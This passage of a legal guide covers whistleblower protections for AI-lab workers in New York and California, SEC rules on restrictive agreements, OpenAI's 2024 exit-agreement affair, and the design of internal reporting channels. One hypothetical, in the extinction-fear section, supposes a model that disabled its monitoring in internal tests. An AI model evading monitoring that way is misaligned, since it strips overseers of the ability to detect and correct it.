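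The critics are right about contractors, whom labs often use for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for covering some of them, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the argument might work for people who have long worked full-time for one company. The criticism is overstated for ordinary employees, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. The narrow definition matters only when an employee reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. How narrow it is remains unclear, since a court could limit it to a lab's safety team or extend it to everyone who helps keep the model's weights secure.

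Under the codified text on FindLaw, a covered employee has to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Section 740 does not spell out this advantage for employees. The employee can also ask for a temporary court order before trial, which stays in force during an appeal.

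SB 53 protects reports to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute presumably means California's. A covered employee in San Francisco who reports a catastrophic risk through James's portal may therefore have no protection under SB 53 for that report, and Section 740 probably doesn't cover her because she works outside New York. If she also reports the risk to her manager or California's Attorney General, SB 53 protects those reports.

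### False claims, securities fraud and the federal bill

Workers get stronger protection under the New York False Claims Act when they report that a company cheated the state or a local government, for example by billing a state agency for security monitoring it never carried out. A worker can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. If her employer retaliates, she can win reinstatement, double her lost pay with interest, and other damages. The Act covers contractors and doesn't require her to tell the employer first. It also protects her if she breaches her contract by giving the government documents, as long as her only purpose is to stop the false claims. The federal False Claims Act offers similar protection when a company cheats the US government.

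Two federal laws protect people who report fraud on investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff of publicly traded companies, and of some of their contractors, who report securities fraud or certain other frauds to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. They generally have only 180 days to complain of retaliation to the Labor Department. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The Dodd-Frank Act also applies to private companies and allows double back pay, but under *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A complaint sent only to James's portal probably qualifies under neither law, so an engineer who thinks her company has lied to investors about its model has reason to report to the SEC too.

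In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill specifically to protect AI workers. According to Luskin, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, even if the problem caused no deaths and did not reach a minimum amount of damage. The bill would also override agreements that force workers into private arbitration.

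The bill was still a proposal when Luskin described it in October 2025. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A company should not tell staff in December 2026 that the bill protects them unless Congress's records show that it has become law.

### A hidden security breach

Suppose an engineer in Manhattan learns that an outsider has copied thousands of New Yorkers' chat logs, including medical details, and that her managers know but have decided to tell nobody. She writes to the Attorney General's office.

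Section 740 protects the employee's report of a concealed data breach better than the other three reports considered here. Concealing the breach violates the SHIELD Act once the 30-day deadline has passed, and she has good grounds to believe that it does. She probably doesn't need to warn her managers first, because they already know about the breach and have chosen not to act. If she reports it on day 10, the company can argue that it still had time to send the notices. She can answer that the law also forbids unreasonable delay, or that the company's weak safeguards were themselves illegal.

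Her position would be weaker if the thief had taken the model's weights but no personal data. The SHIELD Act would not apply, and the RAISE Act requires a report of such a theft only if someone is hurt. If no one was hurt, she would have to show that she reasonably believed the stolen model was a specific danger to the public, or that the company had broken some other law, perhaps by misleading its investors. The whistleblower statute doesn't specify how much evidence of concealment a worker needs before she can bypass her supervisor, so a closer case would be hard to predict.

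### A skipped safety test that no law required

A lab releases a model without testing whether it can help people make biological weapons. The lab never promised to run the test. A researcher in its New York office complains to her manager and then to the Attorney General's office.

Her report may still be protected even though the lab acted legally. Section 740 protects reports based on reasonable mistakes about the law, and a scientist who has read that New York now regulates AI safety might reasonably think the test was required. Courts have given little guidance on how much legal knowledge to expect of her. Her argument would be much harder to make if the lab's lawyers had already told her in writing that no rule required the test.

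She can also rely on the danger to the public. A skipped test doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so this claim depends more on what else she knows. She can point to a specific danger if an earlier version gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen and the lab skipped the test that would have shown whether it had fixed the problem. She probably can't if she knows only that other labs run the test. New York courts do not appear to have decided how this standard applies to an untested AI model.

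A colleague in California would have less protection. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover dangerous conduct that is legal, so he would be protected only if he were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the lab's conduct posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. From January 2027, both should first check whether the lab's published framework promises the test.

### A researcher's general fear of extinction

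Another researcher tells the Attorney General's office that companies are racing to build superintelligent AI, that nobody knows how to control it, and that it could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon made a similar argument in public when he resigned from Anthropic.

Section 740 probably does not protect this report. The danger is clearly substantial enough, but the law also requires it to be specific and to come from a practice of the employer. A warning about an entire industry identifies neither a practice nor how it would cause harm. SB 53 offers no broader protection, because it also requires a "specific and substantial danger", and only covered employees can use that rule.

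The researcher could make the same fear specific by reporting, for example, that a named model disabled its monitoring in four internal tests, that the company plans to let it run its own training experiments next month, and that nobody has repaired the monitor. Section 740 doesn't require the danger to be imminent unless he wants to skip telling his employer. Courts would still have to decide whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is "substantial", and they have no close precedent. A jury might also hear experts disagree about whether his belief was reasonable.

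Punishing an employee for a vague complaint can be legally risky. A long message about extinction may contain one sentence about a disabled monitor or a false public statement, and that sentence could be protected. The Institute for Law & AI identified a related risk for workers under California's SB 53. A covered employee may use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. But if the company discovers who she is, the law protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief.

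### A leak to a journalist

Section 740 doesn't protect an employee who leaks to the press, however serious the danger, because a journalist is neither a supervisor nor a public body. For example, it wouldn't protect an engineer who gave a reporter internal test results showing that a model helps users break into hospital networks, and posting the results on X would be no safer. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among those who can receive protected reports either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing employees who had spoken to a newspaper.

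Federal labor law has a narrow exception that can protect employees who speak to the press together about their pay or working conditions, unless they are supervisors. A complaint that managers punish staff for raising safety concerns might count as being about working conditions, but a complaint about a model's danger to hospitals usually would not. New York's shield law lets professional journalists refuse to name a confidential source. This may keep the engineer's name from her employer, but it gives her no defense if the company identifies her.

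A protected report stays protected even if the employee later leaks to the press. Suppose the engineer told her manager in March, wrote to the Attorney General's office in April and spoke to the reporter in May. The company may dismiss her for the leak, but not for the two earlier reports. If it knew about those reports and fires her in June, a jury may have to decide whether it fired her for the reports or for the leak.

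## Revising confidentiality and separation agreements

A worker deciding whether to answer the alert is more likely to reread her contract than Section 740. If the contract forbids her to tell anyone anything about the company, she may stay silent even though a court would refuse to enforce it. To revise such contracts, the company lists every document that restricts what workers may say, finds the clauses that could deter a report, rewrites them, and tells the people who signed the old versions. Several laws govern the new wording, and each covers only some of the reports that James asked for.

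### SEC Rule 21F-17

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, that includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except for agreements about certain information from a lawyer's work for a client. Once an employee has contacted SEC staff, the rule also lets the staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

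The rule took effect in 2011, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023), and the SEC applies it to private companies. Many AI developers are private, but they still sell securities when they raise money from investors, so their staff may have securities violations to report.

In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held clean-technology company with 236 employees, agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty over its separation agreements (SEC, 2023). The agreements let departing workers file claims with any agency and take part in investigations, but made them give up any money the agency awarded. The SEC uses awards to encourage reports, so it treated the waiver as an impediment to reporting. It did not find that the waiver had kept anyone silent, according to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*.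 The law firm Willkie reports that the investigation focused on 22 agreements, so the penalty was about $10,200 per agreement.

Some lawyers doubt that the SEC's authority is as broad as the rule's opening words, "No person", suggest. Bishop raised the question in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person* after the SEC settled with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their clients. A company with outside investors would be unwise to rely on that doubt.

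The SEC is less likely to bring such a case now than it was in 2023. Debevoise told clients in March 2026 that the agency had de-emphasized actions under the rule. But the SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still penalize a company in late 2031, under a different administration, for an agreement signed in December 2026. The rule covers only communication with the SEC, not with James's office.

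### Trade secrets and the notice employers owe

AI companies treat model weights, training code and many test results as trade secrets, and a worker may have to reveal some of them to explain a problem. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, workers have immunity when they disclose trade secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They also have immunity for disclosures in court filings under seal. A confidential complaint to the Attorney General's office about exposed customer records would clearly be covered.

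The whistleblower immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover a complaint about a dangerous but legal practice, because the worker must suspect a violation. It also applies only to claims under trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue the worker for breach of contract. A well-drafted carve-out in the agreement can protect workers in both situations.

Employers must give notice of the immunity in any agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. The duty applies to agreements signed after May 11, 2016, and to older agreements updated after that date.

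An employer that omits the notice can still sue a worker who steals its trade secrets, but it cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that worker under the Act. Exemplary damages punish willful and malicious theft and can be up to twice the ordinary damages. If an engineer sold training code to a rival and caused a $10 million loss, omitting the notice could prevent the company from recovering up to $20 million in exemplary damages, plus its legal fees. Few engineers could pay that much, so the practical loss is often smaller, but adding the notice costs almost nothing.

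The agreement may simply refer to a policy document, given to the worker, that explains how to report suspected violations. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Beware* cautions that courts had not tested its suggested summary of the immunity, and that an employee might object to any wording other than the statute's own. It recommends that employers who want no risk attach the full provision.

### Contract limits in California and New York

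Under the text of California's SB 53 on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making the disclosures the law protects. A sentence in a security handbook can therefore violate the law, just as a contract term can.

A developer also may not sign a contract that stops a covered employee from making a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects. Those disclosures may well include reporting illegal conduct to New York's Attorney General.

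New York has no equivalent ban for AI safety reports, but Section 740 limits how a company can enforce a restrictive contract, because suing or threatening to sue a worker over a protected disclosure would probably be retaliation. New York courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, but a worker can't know in advance whether they will.

New York regulates agreements about discrimination. Under section 5-336 of the General Obligations Law, a clause that prevents a worker from disclosing facts about a future discrimination claim is void unless it states that she may still speak to certain authorities, including the Attorney General, or to her own lawyer. If she settles a discrimination claim, the company can require confidentiality only if she prefers it, and she must have time to consider the agreement and then to revoke it. Her release of the claim is unenforceable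 if the settlement makes her forfeit money for breaking a confidentiality or non-disparagement term, so a company that uses a standard separation agreement with a forfeiture clause could pay for a release it cannot enforce.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. On May 11 he confirmed that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, his refusal put at risk vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned, which news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million. It was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

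Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on May 17. Departing workers who signed the agreement promised never to criticize OpenAI or do anything that might harm its finances or reputation. They also could not mention that the agreement existed, which helps explain why the terms had stayed out of the news even though they apparently dated from 2017. Workers who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose their vested equity. More than 500 people may have signed.

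OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologized and said he hadn't known about the clawback provisions, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. In a memo, OpenAI told current and former staff that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements and released former staff from theirs, unless the terms also bound the company.

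Those changes dealt with criticism of the company, while reports to the government were a separate problem. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements violated federal whistleblower law. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Monolith had paid its penalty over an award waiver only ten months earlier. Nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action on the complaint.

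OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy, which states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI dates it to October 2024 in its detailed account but to April in its summary. The affair also had effects beyond OpenAI. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had been removing similar terms from its standard severance agreements since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Senator Grassley's federal whistleblower bill followed concern that such agreements were stifling reports to regulators.

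The whistleblower protections that AI companies disclose still vary. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection, though their contracts may include it.

OpenAI's terms were effective because they threatened workers' equity. A worker may doubt that a company would sue over a critical interview, but she can easily imagine an administrator canceling her shares. A review limited to the confidentiality agreements would miss that threat.

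### Listing the documents

The legal department usually keeps the employment templates, but other teams hold many of the documents that restrict speech. Finance or an outside administrator may hold the equity documents, procurement may hold the contractor terms, and the security team may have its own handbook. Whoever leads the review should ask each of them for every version still in force, including those the company no longer hands out.

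| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Offer letters | Confidentiality terms, and policies the letter adopts by reference |
| Invention and confidentiality agreements | A definition of confidential information that includes safety problems; a missing trade secret notice |
| Separation and settlement agreements | Award waivers, non-disparagement terms, statements that the worker has filed no complaint |
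| Equity plans and grants | Powers to cancel or buy back shares, or to bar someone from selling them, for "harmful" conduct |
| Contractor and vendor terms | Whether the vendor's own staff have a carve-out |
| Codes of conduct, compliance manuals and training slides | Instructions to get approval before speaking to a regulator |
| Forms for internal investigations | Bans on discussing the interview |
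| Investor agreements | Confidentiality terms that could stop an investor from contacting the SEC |

The last row is there because Rule 21F-17 protects any individual, not only employees, and Debevoise includes investor materials among the documents to review. Vendors also need attention because a person who labels training data may have signed only her staffing agency's agreement. The AI company can't change that agreement alone, but it can require the agency by contract to use the same carve-out.

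For each document, the list should record when the company used it, how many people signed it, and where to find them. The company will need those details to send notices.

### A clause that fails

The following clause is invented, but it combines mistakes that companies have really made:

> You must not disclose Confidential Information to anyone outside the Company without the Legal Department's written consent. You may report a violation of law to the Securities and Exchange Commission if you give the Company five days' notice first. You confirm that you have filed no complaint about the Company with any agency, and you give up any money an agency might award you for one. You must not speak negatively about the Company to anyone. If you break these promises, the Company may cancel your vested shares.

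Requiring employees to get written consent lets a company control complaints about itself. In 2015, in its first case over a restrictive confidentiality agreement under the rule, the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for a form that employees signed before interviews in internal investigations. The form barred them from discussing the interview without the legal department's approval, and they could be fired if they did. KBR said the form protected the integrity of its reviews, and the SEC had no evidence that it had stopped anyone from coming forward. An AI company could easily use similar wording when it interviews engineers after a security incident.

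Requiring five days' notice is milder than requiring consent, but it still gives the company time to find the worker, pressure her or cut off her access. In 2021 the SEC brought a case against Guggenheim Securities, whose compliance manual told employees to get approval before contacting the agency. Section 740 usually requires workers to tell a supervisor first, but only as a condition of suing for retaliation under that section. It doesn't entitle a company to advance notice of a report to the SEC, though a company might cite it to defend a notice requirement.

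If a separation agreement requires a worker to confirm that she has filed no complaint, a worker who has filed one must reveal a confidential report, lie, or give up her severance pay. CBRE, a real estate firm, paid $375,000 in September 2023 for using such a statement. Its agreement had an exception for reports to the SEC and other agencies, but according to JD Supra, the exception didn't fix the problem because it covered only future complaints.

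Other clauses can undo a carve-out less visibly. Many separation agreements state that they replace all earlier agreements. This could cancel a good carve-out in the employment contract while a separate clause keeps that contract's confidentiality duties in force. A code of conduct that tells staff to send every government inquiry to the legal department has much the same effect on a worker who reads only the code.

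Monolith's mistake was the award waiver, which probably comes from discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces that law, lets employers use settlements in which workers keep the right to file a charge but give up any money from it. Ballard Spahr (2023) warns that the SEC does not allow this. Monolith's agreement also had what Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company* calls "seemingly standard whistleblower language", so checking that an agreement has a whistleblower carve-out is not enough.

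The permission in the second sentence is too narrow in two ways. It names only the SEC, so a worker could reasonably conclude that she may not contact the Attorney General's office or DIGIT. It also covers only "a violation of law", but James asked for reports of unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. The contract would therefore forbid some reports that Section 740 protects, because they concern dangers that break no law.

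Some companies' agreements permit only disclosures that the law compels, such as answers to a subpoena. That exception is too narrow because most whistleblowers come forward voluntarily. In 2016 the SEC brought a case against BlueLinx, whose severance agreement had only that exception. Later that year it brought one against SandRidge Energy, whose agreement banned voluntary cooperation with agencies. Several SandRidge employees and officers had already asked for the wording to change, so a company should treat a departing worker's objection to a clause as a warning that the clause may be unlawful.

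The last two sentences of the sample combine a ban on criticism with a threat to vested shares, as OpenAI did. Without an exception for government agencies, the word "anyone" includes the Attorney General.

### A corrected clause

A company could replace the whole passage with this:

> 1. You may report a possible violation of law, or a possible danger to public health or safety, to any federal, state or local authority. These include the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Attorney General of New York or any other state. You may answer an authority's questions and give it confidential information that relates to the matter.
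>
> 2. You do not need the Company's permission, and you do not have to tell it that you plan to make a report or have made one.
>
> 3. You may accept and keep any award that an authority pays you for information.
>
> 4. The Company will not sue or punish you for a report under paragraph 1, or cancel or withhold your pay, severance or shares because of it, unless you knew the report was false.
>
> 5. Federal law gives you immunity from trade secret claims for certain confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, and for certain sealed court filings. The full text, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), is attached.
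>
> 6. You must otherwise keep Confidential Information secret, including from competitors, the press and the public, unless the law gives you a right to disclose it. Paragraph 1 does not cover legally privileged communications, except where the law lets you disclose them, and does not authorize you to enter systems you have no permission to use.
>
> 7. Paragraphs 1 to 5 override any conflicting term in this agreement, any other agreement between us, or any Company policy, whatever its date.

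Paragraph 1 replaces the permission that named only the SEC. The word "possible" matters because a worker seldom knows whether she has seen an actual violation, and Rule 21F-17 also refers to possible ones. If a company instead copied Section 740's phrase, "substantial and specific danger", an engineer would have to guess how a court would read it before writing to the state. The wider wording will permit some reports that no statute protects, but they would go to public authorities, so the burden on the company is modest.

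Paragraph 2 removes the consent requirement, the five days' notice and the statement about past complaints. However, a worker who relied on paragraph 2 alone and went straight to the Attorney General's portal could lose Section 740's protection. In paragraph 4, the company therefore promises to protect her whether or not the statute does. A company that won't make that promise should at least explain, next to paragraph 2, that under some laws workers are expected to raise a concern internally first.

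Paragraph 3 reverses the award waiver. Monolith's revised agreement likewise stated that nothing in it would impede a worker's ability to receive a "monetary award or bounty" from an authority. If a company also wants a worker to give up individual damages for discrimination, it should put that waiver in a separate sentence that excludes whistleblower awards.

Paragraph 4 replaces the threat to cancel shares. It makes an exception for reports the worker knew were false, so the company can act against deliberate lies without punishing honest mistakes. Managers may be tempted to use the exception against anyone whose complaint turns out to be wrong, so the company should let only a senior lawyer invoke it.

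Paragraph 5 adds the missing trade secret notice, paragraph 6 keeps the ordinary duty of secrecy, and paragraph 7 deals with contradictions in other documents. The company should still correct those documents, because a worker who reads only the old code of conduct will not see paragraph 7.

The corrected version has no non-disparagement term. A company that wants one in a negotiated settlement with a senior executive can add one that is subject to paragraphs 1 to 5. In a standard exit agreement, a term that silences ordinary criticism is hard to justify after what happened to OpenAI.

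### Weights, code and security details

Companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A rival that obtained a model's weights would get the result of an enormous training run by copying a file. Criminals could use a description of an unrepaired security flaw the same day they obtained it. An exception for government reports needn't weaken protection against either, because it changes only whom employees may tell about a problem and leaves the rules on access and copying in place.

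Workers seldom need to send model weights to make a complaint. A researcher who reports that a model gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen needs the model's name, the date and the test results. The company can keep a general security rule against copying weights off its systems, and its policy can invite workers to tell an authority where the weights are so that officials can arrange secure access. An explicit ban on giving weights to the government would be riskier, because in an unusual case the weights might be the evidence and the ban might impede a report.

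Stealing a trade secret to benefit a competitor is still a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. The federal immunity doesn't cover selling a trade secret to a rival or posting it online, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material. An engineer who uses a colleague's password to collect evidence may still have broken the law, even if her complaint is correct.

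Bulk copying is a harder problem. Suppose a worker downloads 40,000 files to her own laptop, but only 12 of them document the problem she is reporting. Paragraph 1 lets her give authorities information "that relates to the matter", so the company keeps its contractual claim over the unrelated files. The company should not replace that phrase with "strictly necessary", because she can't know in advance what investigators will need.

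Legal advice also stays protected. If executives ask a lawyer whether they must report a data breach, an engineer in the meeting may generally report the breach but not the lawyer's answer. Companies sometimes try to extend this protection by copying a lawyer on every sensitive email, but that doesn't make the underlying facts privileged. A policy that suggested otherwise could deter lawful reports.

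Some risk remains once information reaches the government, since hackers break into public agencies too, but the law reduces the risk of deliberate release. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing the reports to other agencies. New York's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and law enforcement records whose release would interfere with an investigation. A company worried about careless handling could put the address of the Attorney General's secure portal in its policy, so workers don't send sensitive details by ordinary email.

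### Telling the people who signed

New templates don't change the agreements people have already signed. The company should first stop using the old forms, then write to everyone who signed them, including former staff and contractors. Notifying former staff matters most, because they are often freer to speak and the company can't reach them through training.

The letter should identify the old terms and state that the company will not enforce them against anyone who reports to an authority. It should include the new clause and confirm that vested shares are safe. If the old agreement forbade people to mention its existence, the letter should lift that ban. It should not ask recipients whether they have ever made a report.

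A company can generally give up its own rights under a contract without the other party's signature, so it does not need former workers to sign a new agreement. Asking them to sign would delay the correction and might make them suspect a trick. Adding new duties for workers, however, usually requires their consent.

CBRE's case shows what a large company may have to do to fix its agreements. It notified the 884 people who had signed its separation agreement in 2021 and 2022, changed more than 300 agreements and policy templates across 61 countries, and required over 100,000 employees to take updated training. The SEC said the penalty would have been higher without CBRE's cooperation. Monolith also wrote to its former employees. A lab with 200 former employees could notify them with one carefully written email and keep a list of the addresses that bounced.

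The company can present such a letter as a clarification. Some lawyers will worry that it admits the old terms were illegal, but that risk is small compared with the risk of leaving the terms in force. Monolith and CBRE both revised their agreements after learning that the SEC was investigating. A company that acts before an investigation will have a better answer if an investigator asks about its agreements.

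Frontier developers with covered employees in California must also give them clear notice of their rights under SB 53. They can post a permanent notice in each workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Alternatively, they can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges receiving it. A company could include the new contract clause in the annual notice, but it should send the notice to all staff because Section 740 and the corrected clause apply well beyond the safety team.

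## Setting up an internal reporting channel

Workers whose contracts let them report to the authorities will tell the company first only if they know how and expect an answer. The company needs to hear about problems early because it can stop a faulty agent within minutes of learning about it and may have only 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state. Workers in New York also have a reason to report internally first, because Section 740 usually protects an outside report only if they have already told a supervisor.

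### What research shows about internal reports

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose workers used internal reporting systems more heavily tended to face fewer lawsuits and fines later, although managers often see a large number of complaints as a bad sign. They analyzed more than 1.2 million internal reports from US public companies that used the hotline system of one vendor, NAVEX, and adjusted for differences such as company size.

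Companies with internal reporting one standard deviation above average (more reports than about five out of six other companies) had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

The study can't show that reports prevented lawsuits, because companies weren't randomly assigned to receive more of them. Honest managers may both encourage complaints and avoid being sued. If so, a company with bad managers would gain little by advertising its hotline. Every company in the study had a NAVEX system, so the results don't compare having a channel with having none. Still, they give a board good reason not to treat a rise in reports as a sign that lawsuits are coming.

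Most whistleblowers report to their employer first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that they did so in 75 percent of successful SEC cases in 2021. AIWI found that they also did so in all six AI cases it studied in which the whistleblower's identity is known. Both figures leave out workers who had no need to report outside the company because it fixed the problem.

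AIWI also reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. That high share is partly expected, because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But figures like this have led the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, to advise workers to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. Some of the engineers a company wants to hear from will have read that advice.

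There is less evidence about AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October survey in which 82 percent of respondents said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity. The survey came from Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, and an "accuracy concern" could be about an exaggerated sales slide, so the 82 percent does not measure how common hidden dangers are. Still, because some workers fear losing equity, a channel's policy should promise that a good-faith report will not affect anyone's shares.

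In a survey by the AI vendor Writer, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior internally, according to HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation*. The respondents use AI at work rather than build it. AIWI has been surveying staff at six leading developers about barriers to speaking up, using a questionnaire developed with Coventry University. It plans to publish a report.

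### California's rules and two published policies

New York law does not require AI companies to have a reporting channel, so the best legal model available is California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to have one. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. It must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law does not specify who should receive reports or how soon anyone must read them.

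Two leading developers have published policies that fill in some of those details. OpenAI (2026) replaced its three-page 2024 policy with a 13-page version dated January 12. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety commitments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and directors; apparently also research partners and outside evaluators |
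| Subject | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous route | The Integrity Line, with two-way messages | A platform run by NAVEX |
| Recipient | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Complaints about the recipient | A check for conflicts before a misconduct case is assigned | Anthropic's president |
| Review of the channel itself | None described | Ongoing monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

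AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's and finds that it at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their own policies. xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), does promise anonymous reporting of noncompliance. xAI said it kept its full policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That is a poor reason, because contractors and job applicants would also want to know how the company treats people who raise concerns.

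### Who may use the channel

A company could open its channel only to covered employees, the safety staff whom SB 53 requires it to serve. That would keep out some irrelevant complaints, but an anonymous channel can't check job titles without weakening the anonymity. The company would also not hear from a contractor who notices medical records in the training data she labels, though she could still report them through the Attorney General's portal.

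The channel should accept reports from anyone who works or has worked for the company, including through an agency. The reporting link should open without a company login so that former staff and people on their own devices can use it.

OpenAI's policy is broad, but the company asks some contractors to go to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI's employees and isn't an emergency. That makes sense for a dispute about an agency's payroll, but an agency can't fix a problem with a model and may be afraid of losing its client. Former employees appear only in the policy's appendix for the European Union, where the law requires the company to protect them.

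### Anonymous contact in both directions

Like the Attorney General's portal, a typical anonymous platform gives each reporter a code she can use to return and to read and answer questions. According to OpenAI's policy, the company cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous user of its Integrity Line. A form that requires a company's single sign-on is not anonymous, even if it is labeled that way, and neither is a shared email inbox.

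Anonymity brings in people who would otherwise stay silent, but it makes their reports harder to investigate and weakens their legal position. If the company later fires a reporter, she may have to prove that she made the report. The platform should therefore show a reminder to keep the code it gives her and a copy of what she wrote.

She may also have to prove that she told "a supervisor", as Section 740 requires, and a vendor's website is not a supervisor. The company can largely solve this by stating in its policy that it treats any report through the channel as a report to a supervisor, and by forwarding each report to a manager who can correct the problem. That statement would not bind a court, but the company would struggle to argue against its own policy.

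Investigators can expose a whistleblower by accident. If she describes one log file and they request only that file, her team will guess who complained. They should request a week of logs from several systems and paraphrase her report when they interview her colleagues. If investigators know her name, Debevoise advises them not to share it, partly because doing so could taint the investigation.

### Who receives reports

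Legal departments often receive complaints because lawyers know which deadlines a report may trigger. But the lawyers represent the company, so a worker who is thinking of suing it has good reason to be wary of them. OpenAI now gives the coordinating role to its Compliance team. AIWI welcomed the change but could not tell how independent the team is of Legal, HR and senior executives.

Anthropic sends reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who knows the subject. AIWI identified the officer at the time as Jared Kaplan, who would need little explanation of why a skipped evaluation matters. But an officer responsible for a safety program is badly placed to judge a complaint that the program is failing, even if the complaint doesn't mention him. The policy makes an exception for reports about the officer's own behavior, but this only partly solves the problem.

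An outside recipient, such as a law firm or an independent ombudsman, has no career at the company to protect and can take a complaint about the chief executive. But an outsider can't read internal logs or shut down an AI agent, and still depends on the company for fees. A law firm that defends the company against its own employees should not receive these reports.

Most companies should have an outside vendor take in reports and employees act on them. The vendor's platform can send each report at once to two people with different bosses, such as the head of compliance and a senior safety engineer, so that neither can suppress it alone. The form should let the reporter exclude either of them. Reports about top executives should go to an outside lawyer who answers to the independent directors.

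Including the safety engineer also helps reports qualify for protection under California's SB 53. Besides reports to the authorities, the law protects reports to someone with authority over the worker, or to another *covered employee* with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A compliance officer with no role in managing safety incidents may not fit either category.

### Safety concerns and personnel complaints

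A personnel complaint is usually about whether someone broke a rule. An investigator interviews people, reaches a finding and recommends discipline if warranted. A safety concern may be about a decision that competent people disagree on, such as whether a model is ready for release, and it may need an answer within hours.

OpenAI assigns an investigator to misconduct reports and reaches a finding. For a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts instead consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation.

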